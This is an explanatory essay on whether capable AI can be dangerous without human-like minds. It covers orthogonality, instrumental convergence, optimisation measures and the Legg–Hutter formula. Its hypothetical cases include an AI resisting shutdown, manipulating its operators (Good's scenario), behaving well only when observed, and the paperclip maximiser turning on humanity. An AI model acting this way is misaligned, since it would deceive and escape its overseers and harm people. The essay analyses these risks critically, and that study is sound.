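# Can broadly capable AI be dangerous without thinking like a human?

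## What the question asks

Many researchers who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) say that a system would be dangerous if it were very good at steering events towards particular outcomes, could do so in many areas of life, and gave no weight to human interests. They say the danger has little to do with machines becoming conscious, turning malicious or coming to think as people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built the best-known versions of this argument. Some critics doubt that a machine can have goals of its own at all. Others think that anything clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to question a bad goal, and others would build capable systems that don't pursue goals. Much of the disagreement depends on what "thinking like a human" means, and people on every side use the phrase loosely.

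AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, shows that a machine can get results people care about by non-human means, though it isn't considered a threat to humanity. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks, and does this better than teams of human specialists with expensive equipment. Yet Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) write in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that AlphaFold "knows nothing about proteins". It works on correlations between strings of bits, some of which count as inputs and some as outputs. It represents each sequence in far more dimensions than a chemist would use, and finds relationships there that people may have no way of writing down.

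### Four meanings of "human-like"

"Human-like cognition" can mean conscious experience, human drives and emotions, human ways of reasoning, or moral reflection on one's own goals. A system can have some of these and lack the others.

A system has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that system, such as feeling pain or seeing red. People also use "conscious" to mean real understanding or self-awareness, which causes confusion. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word only for felt experience. They think a superintelligent machine would have to be extremely good at modelling itself, but they guess that it would not have to feel anything, much as a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly separates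 consciousness from situational awareness, a model's ability to report facts about itself and to tell, for instance, a test from real use. Researchers study that ability purely through behaviour, and a system with no inner life could still use it to behave well only when observed.

Whether machines will ever have experiences is an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who warns against linking consciousness too quickly to intelligence or language just because they go together in humans. By the same reasoning, showing that a machine feels nothing would not be evidence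 that its abilities are limited.

Some writers think consciousness affects how dangerous AI is. Erik Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, starts with an extreme case, a lookup table that stores a reply for every possible input and reads it out. The table would be astronomically large, but it could act intelligently. Hoel argues that only theories that infer consciousness from behaviour alone could call it conscious, and thinks those theories fail. If engineers could build AI that was provably non-conscious, Hoel argues, a system that knew this about itself would have no moral reason to resist shutdown for its own sake, and nobody, human or machine, could argue that AIs deserve to replace people. Hoel grants that deception, misuse and runaway self-improvement would remain problems, and that a non-conscious AI might still resist shutdown for the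 sake of some greater good.

That last concession matters because Hoel's account depends on what the system believes about its own moral standing, and that belief removes only one motive for resisting. A system could also resist because its task would go unfinished, whether or not it believes it deserves to live.

Drives and emotions are separate from experience, at least in principle. A chess engine guards its king without fear of losing it. Dietrich and colleagues expect that a machine with a human-like psychology would suffer and would probably fear death, which is one of their reasons for thinking it wrong to build one. People who warn about AI need to assume only a machine that acts to keep itself running, for whatever reason.

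AlphaFold is the example of reasoning differently from humans. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more familiar example when they remark that submarines move through water without swimming as humans do.

Moral reflection is the capacity to ask whether a goal is worth having, and to drop it if the answer is no. This capacity need not come with intelligence, though the two are easy to conflate because the people who discuss them tend to have both. A dog presumably feels pain and fear but does no moral philosophy. Language models can write a competent page of moral philosophy, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Dietrich and colleagues point to similar separations among humans, citing research on how widely empathy varies and the everyday observation that people who excel at science or persuasion can be very poor at caring about others.

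The same paper attributes some of the confusion to the term "human intelligence", which AI researchers have treated as a target from the field's beginnings without ever defining it precisely. They often define it as whatever most humans have, but that includes motivation, emotion and social life as well as problem-solving. More abstract definitions also fail. Defining general intelligence as the ability to compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, would include a laptop, while defining it as playing chess or passing a physics exam makes it too narrow to be general. Dietrich and colleagues instead suggest an ideal, a system that can solve any problem it recognises as a problem, within the limits of resources and computability. Humans fall short of this ideal because we recognise peaceful coexistence as a problem but have not solved it.

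So a system's danger is better judged by what it can bring about than by whether it is "human-level". Dietrich and colleagues do give the sceptics some support, however. Many researchers now count motivation as part of intelligence, and Dietrich and colleagues say that in deep-learning systems the motivation lies outside the machine, with the user or the trainer. ChatGPT, they say, does nothing until a human asks it a question.

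### The terms, and how a language model becomes an agent

*Capability* means what a system can reliably bring about, regardless of how it works inside. AlphaFold, for example, is capable of predicting protein shapes, whether or not it knows anything about proteins. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of domains in which a system is capable, including ones that nobody specially built it for. An assistant that can draft a contract and find the fault in a computer program is more general than a chess engine, which is a *narrow system*, capable in only one domain. Theorists have tried to express generality as a single number, but in practice a system's abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over a hundred expert contributors, calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged" because in early 2026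 the leading ones could answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture.

*Strategic capability* is the ability to plan in the real world while taking account of other agents, obstacles and one's own situation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), gives the human example of Admiral Nelson, who could be bold because he had judged from the record that his opponents were inexperienced at sea.

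*Optimisation* means selecting, from many possible actions or outcomes, those that score high on some measure, as a route planner does when it compares thousands of routes and returns the fastest. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about certain outcomes. For example, a program whose job is to get someone to Lisbon by Friday might search for flights, pay for one, and book another if the airline cancels. That program *wants* the trip to happen in a purely behavioural sense, because it reliably steers towards the trip and works around obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, here the arrival in Lisbon. An *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only as a means, such as getting a working credit card.

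Most of the current argument concerns language models, which start out quite unlike the Lisbon program. A developer takes a network with billions of adjustable numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document plausibly. The next stage is called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or whole courses of action, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the developer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from this later stage. Learning to predict text makes the model more human-like because it is rewarded for matching what people wrote. Reinforcement learning can make it less so, because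 it rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it that way.

To turn such a model into an agent, a programmer connects it to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. One instruction can start a very long series of actions, so an agent is not much like a chatbot that sits idle until somebody types a question. The instruction still comes from a person, though, and a defender of Dietrich and colleagues could fairly say that the motivation does too.

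### Early warnings

The worry is much older than these systems. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Alan Turing raised it again in 1951, saying that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a milder remark from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species ought to feel greatly humbled.

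Wiener argued that people could lose control of machines they had built, against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. The evidence was the draughts-playing programs of the day. They chose moves by adding up weighted factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and they revised the weights by reviewing the record of earlier games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. They were also fast, and Wiener feared that people would understand what such a machine was doing only after it had finished. If we cannot step in once the machine is running, the outcome depends on whether "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really have. Wiener's example was a bottle factory set to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner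 learns that it should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener makes a second argument in the same article, but it is weaker for this question. He wrote that slaveholders want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. That may be true of slaves, but they are people with wills of their own, so the comparison, unlike the bottle factory example, assumes the human-like psychology that is in dispute.

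The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway growth. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by performance alone, as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes in full. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, which was wrong, and that it would probably contain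 vast artificial neural circuitry, which now seems more accurate.

By 1970 Good was asking something close to the modern question. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good argued that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", a word Good put in quotation marks. Good evidently saw no contradiction in a takeover by machines that felt nothing. Good thought that if machines took over, humanity died out, and machines turned out to be incapable of consciousness, their society would carry on in a complex way with no one there to be interested in it.

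### Two claims to judge separately

Wiener's factory owner and Good's humans both lose, but in different ways, and people who argue about AI risk often shift from one kind of loss to the other. The *serious-damage claim* is that a broadly capable system could cause very large harm if people design, train or use it badly. The stronger *loss-of-control claim* is that such a system could permanently disempower or destroy humanity through its own pursuit of outcomes.

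A machine can cause catastrophic harm without taking control from anyone. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. It would not have taken control from anyone, because people gave it the power to launch. The loss-of-control claim also requires that the system keep pursuing its outcome after people notice and try to stop it, that it be able to defeat them, and that the result be irreversible. A critic can deny any of these conditions and still accept that the missile machine is just as dangerous. Similarly, a long list of accidents and abuses, however well documented, does not show that a machine could win a contest against humanity.

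Official assessments now separate the two as well. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as one category of risk and malfunctions as another, with separate chapters in the latter for unreliability and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists assessing loss-of-control risk separately from assessing system safety. The evidence differs too. Some of the harms that Bengio and colleagues describe, such as fraud with AI-generated content, are already happening. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Such a judgement dates quickly, and it leaves open whether a system with those capabilities would have any reason to use them against us.

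## The argument that optimisation is enough

People who make the loss-of-control claim think that a capable enough system would have a reason to act against us, and that almost any goal would supply one. They built the case up in pieces. Yudkowsky did much of the groundwork in a book chapter and a run of blog posts around 2008. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave two of the premises their names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and of which Soares is president, set out a fuller version in *The Problem* (2024), and the two of them argued it at book length in 2025. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

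1. A system's power to do great harm or good lies in its ability to steer events towards particular outcomes, however it does this inside.
2. That ability does not stop at the human level.
3. A system with enough of it will behave as though it wants things.
4. More or less any level of this ability can go with more or less any final goal.
5. Systems that people build with anything like today's methods will very probably end up with goals their makers did not intend.
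6. Most such goals give a system reasons to gather resources and prevent interference, at our expense (instrumental convergence).

The conclusion is that a system that far outmatched us would probably destroy us. MIRI writes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

MIRI cites the board game Go as part of its evidence that machines won't stall at the human level. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting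 ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. This evidence doesn't prove that AI will advance in science or politics as it did in Go, where a program can play itself endlessly and every game has a clear result, but it does make the human level seem an unlikely place for progress to stop.

### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, introduces the idea of an optimisation process, a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. One example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can say with confidence where the car will end up. Natural selection is also an optimisation process, and it produces wings and eyes without a mind.

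In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turns this into a number. First rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The resulting fraction is the chance of doing as well by picking at random. Finally, take the base-2 logarithm of its inverse, which gives an answer in bits:

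optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Say the program booking a trip to Lisbon finds the best of 1,024 possible itineraries. Only 1 in 1,024 is at least that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so the program has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If it finds only the fourth-best itinerary, the fraction is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, which is 8 bits. The worst itinerary scores zero, because every itinerary is at least that good. Each extra bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits is about one in a million.

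To use the formula, one has to know what the system prefers, and it is possible to cheat by choosing preferences that fit the outcome. Any string of thirty coin flips is a perfect hit if we suppose that some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore accepts a supposed goal only if it improves our predictions by more than it complicates the explanation. A coin that always lands heads doesn't "want" heads, because "it always lands heads" already accounts for the facts.

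The result also depends on which random baseline we use. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, makes this explicit by starting from a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the system did nothing.

Bits also don't measure difficulty. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, a reader considered a program that has to output ten million binary digits, all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings are right, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can achieve it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has seen the trick, and that it would be the harder one for a program trying strings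 blindly. That seems right, but it means that bits measure how unlikely a result was, not how clever anything had to be to reach it.

Yudkowsky never equated intelligence with raw optimisation power, measured in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The definition includes "cross-domain" because bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to do both by watching them. It includes "efficient" because resources can substitute for intelligence. A program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one, and evolution used billions of years of trial and error to make butterflies, which no engineer can make. Yudkowsky thinks human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same time and number of experiments, so he divides the optimisation achieved by the resources used.

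The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, division gives them the same score. But an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and the second mind is probably better designed. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a rough ordering, in which a system counts as more intelligent if it does better with the same resources.

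Efficiency matters less to whether a system is dangerous, since a wasteful process can still hit its target. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that if an AI breaks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone dismisses the AI as mechanical and "not really intelligent". A system with little power to steer events can't do much harm or much good, however human its thoughts may be. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) similarly gives a working definition of intelligence based on performance seen from outside, and leaves open whether consciousness, brute calculation or something else produces it.

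Nobody has worked out how many bits of optimisation it would take to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky grants that exact measurement is impossible outside small formal problems, so we can't use the measure to determine whether a given system is dangerous. It does let us define "powerful" without referring to how people think.

### Kasparov and the missing gear

Chess is a good test of whether a machine needs the human ingredients, because one of the greatest players said beforehand what it would lack. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, told an interviewer that he would never lose to a machine and that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In the first game of his February 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer offered a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move".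 He might have offered the pawn himself, because he sensed that Black's pawns were loose and the king exposed, but he had believed that computers couldn't see such things. He lost that game but won the match, partly by denying the computer anything concrete to calculate towards. He decided he had a few years left, but lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for their book, that Kasparov was right that Deep Blue lacked a certain "gear" but wrong about what followed from that. Deep Blue had no trained intuition for a position, only what they call a fairly simple way of scoring one. But it examined hundreds of millions of positions a second, deep enough for the long-term effects of a weak pawn structure to influence its choice of moves. It also had no passion for chess. A rising human player who lost all desire to win would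 be crippled, because people need that desire to play well, but Deep Blue's programmers had found a way for it to play well without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to emotions. People investigate odd things because they feel curious, and without curiosity they would miss a lot. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on their website, argues that a machine could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, and investigate whenever that outweighs the time and resources needed to get it. It could also set time aside for oddities with no obvious use, because it has noticed that these sometimes turn out to be useful. In place of boredom, it could calculate when to stop exploring new options and stick with the best one found.

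The chess story concerns one game with fixed rules, and it shows only that a program can lack a human ingredient without playing worse. Yudkowsky and Soares grant part of Kasparov's point. Current programs such as Stockfish combine search with neural networks that evaluate a position without searching ahead. These programs are much stronger than Deep Blue, and they play worse without the networks. So something like intuition does help, even in chess, but programmers didn't have to copy it from a grandmaster.

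### Wanting as behaviour

Stockfish also illustrates what "wanting" means in this argument. It defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wanting" to win in a passage that Lawfare quotes from their book. *Learning to Want*, from the book's online resources, uses the word in the same behavioural sense for AI in general. Used this way, the word can apply to a computer even if philosophers such as John Searle are right that computers cannot have desires of their own.

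Saying that an AI "wants" something can still imply that it has feelings. Bostrom has the same worry about the word "drive", which other writers use for the goals that almost any advanced AI might adopt, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People reliably file their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

The chess example has an obvious problem. Stockfish plans brilliantly within the game but has no model of the world outside it, so it does nothing to stop you if you tip the board over or refuse to move its pieces. It wants to win in a much narrower sense than a person does, or than the Lisbon program wants the trip to happen, since that program books another flight when the airline cancels. A system that could threaten anyone would need to want things in this broader sense, with goals that extend to the world where people can interfere.

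Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce persistence. Lawfare quotes them as saying that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". A chess engine comes to protect its queen because doing so reliably helps it to win. By the same logic, if developers reward a system for finishing long tasks full of obstacles, they reward whatever inside it makes it keep going. Companies are trying to build such agents, because an assistant that gives up easily isn't very useful. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how far the persistence would extend beyond the tasks that developers set.

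### The orthogonality thesis

We can't infer from any of this what a system will want, and according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, we can't infer it from the system's intelligence either. The name comes from geometry. Intelligence and final goals are like two axes at right angles, and a possible mind can sit almost anywhere on the graph.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The basic case for the thesis follows from this definition, because searching for a good plan is much the same work whatever the plan is for. If you reverse the sign of a chess program's scores, it will look for ways to lose as skilfully as it previously looked for ways to win.

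Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a very intelligent mind would come to see what is good and be moved to act on it. The first draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. On Hume's view, a machine could know everything about ethics and remain unmoved. Bostrom's other replies don't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Its workings might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

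Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that any *fully* rational being would grasp and obey, but a machine that lacked some part of full rationality could still easily outwit us.

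In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a fable about bird-like aliens who evolved to find it deeply correct to have a prime number of stones in the nest. To the birds, thirteen is correct and nine is incorrect. A visitor who doesn't care about stones isn't disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct, and more intelligence wouldn't make that visitor start counting. Our own moral questions presumably look much the same from outside, though a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths will say that the fable assumes what it is meant to show.

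Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, defended a narrower version. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He constructs examples, starting from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run, and moving on to physically possible agents.

Bostrom includes "more or less" in the thesis because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A bigger weakness is that the thesis relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill in finding means to an end. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that *general* intelligence includes the ability to question one's ends. Anyone who shares their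 view can accept every step above and still object to how people use the thesis.

### Paperclips

Bostrom's examples of strange goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and making as many paperclips as possible. In the paperclip example, now the standard illustration, a machine far more capable than us has no other goal. While people can still switch it off, its best plan may be to run the factory well and be pleasant to deal with. But making more paperclips requires more metal and energy, and a strong enough machine could take what people are using. Our bodies also contain usable matter, and we might try to interfere. Once the machine predicts that a world without us would contain more paperclips, it turns on us. Bostrom therefore warns against relying on a system's good behaviour when that behaviour is only a means to another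 goal.

The machine in this story neither hates nor misunderstands anyone, and people more often miss the second point. Anything able to outwit humanity could work out that its owner didn't want the planet turned into paperclips, but it would give that knowledge no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares say they worry that such an AI won't care what we want, not that it won't know.

The example leaves unclear where the goal came from. In the familiar telling, an owner asks for paperclips and gets too many, much as Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) centres on a similar worry, that engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives but people can't write down everything they care about. But the goal might not come from an order at all. Developers could train a system for something sensible and find that it had come to pursue some by-product of the training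 that no human would value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange actions "that nobody asked for and nobody wanted". A better instruction would save the factory owner in the first case but wouldn't help in the second, because the machine never took the instruction as its goal.

### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

Yudkowsky and Soares think two habits of thought mislead people about AI. One is anthropomorphism, thinking of an AI as if it were human. The other is thinking of it as a "mere machine", which they suggest calling "mechanomorphism". Kasparov's 1989 prediction was an example of mechanomorphism. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate anthropomorphism with old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never worked out why an insect would find her attractive, because they took their own attraction to her to be a fact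 about her.

People tend to imagine other minds as human-like even when they explicitly believe otherwise. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes experiments by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories about God, they described someone in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group heard similar stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. They also made it human-like, though less so than the first group did with God.

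Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule to arguments on their own side. They reject the claim that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge, because it assumes human-like emotions without giving a reason to expect them. They also reject the prediction that an AI will carry on blindly with its task until it wipes us out, never knowing that we would have objected. They agree that AI is likely to wipe us out, but argue that a machine that is good at predicting the world wouldn't be blind in the way a runaway lawnmower is. *The Matrix* makes both mistakes, because its machines are cold but also disgusted by human emotion. By the same standard, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reject Wiener's comparison between clever machines and clever slaves.

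The 2008 chapter also describes what Yudkowsky called the giant cheesecake fallacy. An example is arguing that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would have any goal that led it to do so. Yudkowsky's first serious example is an argument for caution, that we shouldn't build a powerful AI because it could overwhelm all human resistance.

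If we can't use the human case to predict that an AI will be kind, we also can't use it to predict that an AI will be cruel. Yudkowsky warns against saying what "AIs" in general will want, since two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that we have to look instead at how developers make a particular system and how it behaves.

### Which premises are conceptual, and which are empirical

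The first premise, about steering power, is mostly conceptual. It identifies the property that matters for harm, and one can judge it by asking whether a system without that property could do what the argument describes. Orthogonality, at least as Bostrom states it, is also conceptual. It is a claim about which minds are possible, so no experiment on a language model could refute it, though a philosophical argument might.

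*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of moving between a modest claim, that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, and a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between them. This is a fair criticism of one common defence. The entry on the *orthogonality thesis* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, argues that the space of possible minds is enormous and that it contains minds with almost any kind of goal. That may well be true, but developers don't pick minds at random. They choose the training data and the rewards, and they discard systems they don't like. Bostrom noted that the thesis doesn't tell us how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. He did guess, in 2012, that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than one that values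 human welfare, but that was a guess about engineering.

The premises about the human level, wanting and unintended goals are empirical predictions about what developers can build and what training does to it. Instrumental convergence is only partly empirical. Whether a given goal makes resources useful is partly a matter of logic, but whether a real system would seek resources for that reason, and whether it could succeed, depends on the system and on what people do to stop it.

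So one can accept both conceptual premises and still expect AI to turn out well. Someone who thinks current training reliably produces systems with roughly the goals their makers intended can agree with Bostrom about what is possible but disagree with MIRI about what developers are likely to produce.

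## What breadth of capability adds

A chess engine such as Stockfish poses no threat to people because it models only the game. It chooses moves using a description of the position, the rules for moving the pieces, and a way of scoring the positions that might follow. None of these includes people or an off switch, and legal moves can only change what is on the board. Switching the engine off would make it lose a game it was winning, but its search doesn't include that event, so it can't plan to prevent it.

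Faster hardware doesn't change this. With a million times the computing power, the engine would calculate further ahead in the game but still couldn't consider anything outside it. The same is true of Go programs, even those that far surpass human players. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives a simple test of this narrowness. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

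Suppose a system searched as well as Stockfish, but its model of the world also covered the opponent, the tournament organiser and the computer that records the result. It would have many more ways to get a win recorded, and some of them could hurt people. Whether it would act outside the game is a separate question, but a chess engine can't include such actions in its search.

Breadth also makes a system harder to stop. A program that can only book flights to Lisbon fails if the airport closes, but one that can also book trains, ferries and hire cars can find another route. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks one way of reaching a goal is less effective when the system has ten others. This applies to a single system that can draw on all its skills at once, but developers might instead spread the same skills over many separate services.

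### A narrow system in the wrong hands

Narrow systems can still be dangerous. MegaSyn is a program that proposes molecules which might work as drugs. Its developers, at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, normally had it avoid toxic molecules, but to explore how it could be misused, they had it look for them instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands, including known chemical weapons, according to *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

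MegaSyn could do harm only through somebody who wanted poisons. People chose its aim and would have had to do everything else that turns a proposed molecule into a weapon. The program had no model of those steps, and it wouldn't have resisted if its developers had deleted it. The case is good evidence for the serious-damage claim, but it doesn't support the loss-of-control claim. Keeping a tool like MegaSyn away from malicious users removes most of the danger, but a broad system that pursued its own outcomes would need a different remedy, because it could be dangerous even if all its users meant well.

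### A formula for general competence

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any machine, and breadth is central to their definition. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and others, and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

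The symbol π stands for the *agent*. Formally, it is just a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action. The rule could describe a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

An *environment*, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1.

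V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because its shortest description is usually the string itself.

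The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. E contains infinitely many environments, so an average over them can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

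In a toy case with three environments, a specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the other two, while a generalist is mediocre in all three. The generalist has the higher sum because of its breadth.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
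| Weighted total, Υ | | | 0.125 | 0.525 |

The specialist gets 0.125 × 1 = 0.125. The generalist gets 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, more than four times as much, even though it is worse at everything the specialist can do.

Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue. It does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere, so its score is very low. They compare it with a crude learning program that records which action has worked best after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. The crude program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it picks up simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

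One weakness of the formula, which Legg and Hutter partly acknowledge, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. They note that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even a small change in K can greatly change an agent's score. If a different language made C the one-bit environment and A the three-bit one, the specialist's score would rise from 0.125 to 0.5, while the generalist's would stay the same. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a perverse choice of language can push an agent's score close to the top or the bottom of the scale.

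The weights also make the formula a poor guide to danger. Describing an environment as complicated as human society would take a huge number of bits, so performance there adds almost nothing to the total score. A machine that could outmanoeuvre every government but was hopeless in simpler environments would score close to zero. The argument about danger depends on a narrower kind of breadth, across the domains of the world people live in.

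### AIXI

AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Armstrong used to defend the orthogonality thesis, has the highest possible score. It starts with every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it rules out the environments that don't fit and reweights the rest. It then calculates the reward it could expect from every possible course of action across the remaining environments. It takes the first step of the best course, observes what happens, and repeats the process.

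This definition contains nothing human. AIXI has no curiosity, intuition, language or social instincts, though it will explore when exploring is likely to increase its reward. Hutter nevertheless proved that it eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. This makes it hard to argue that general competence is human-like by definition.

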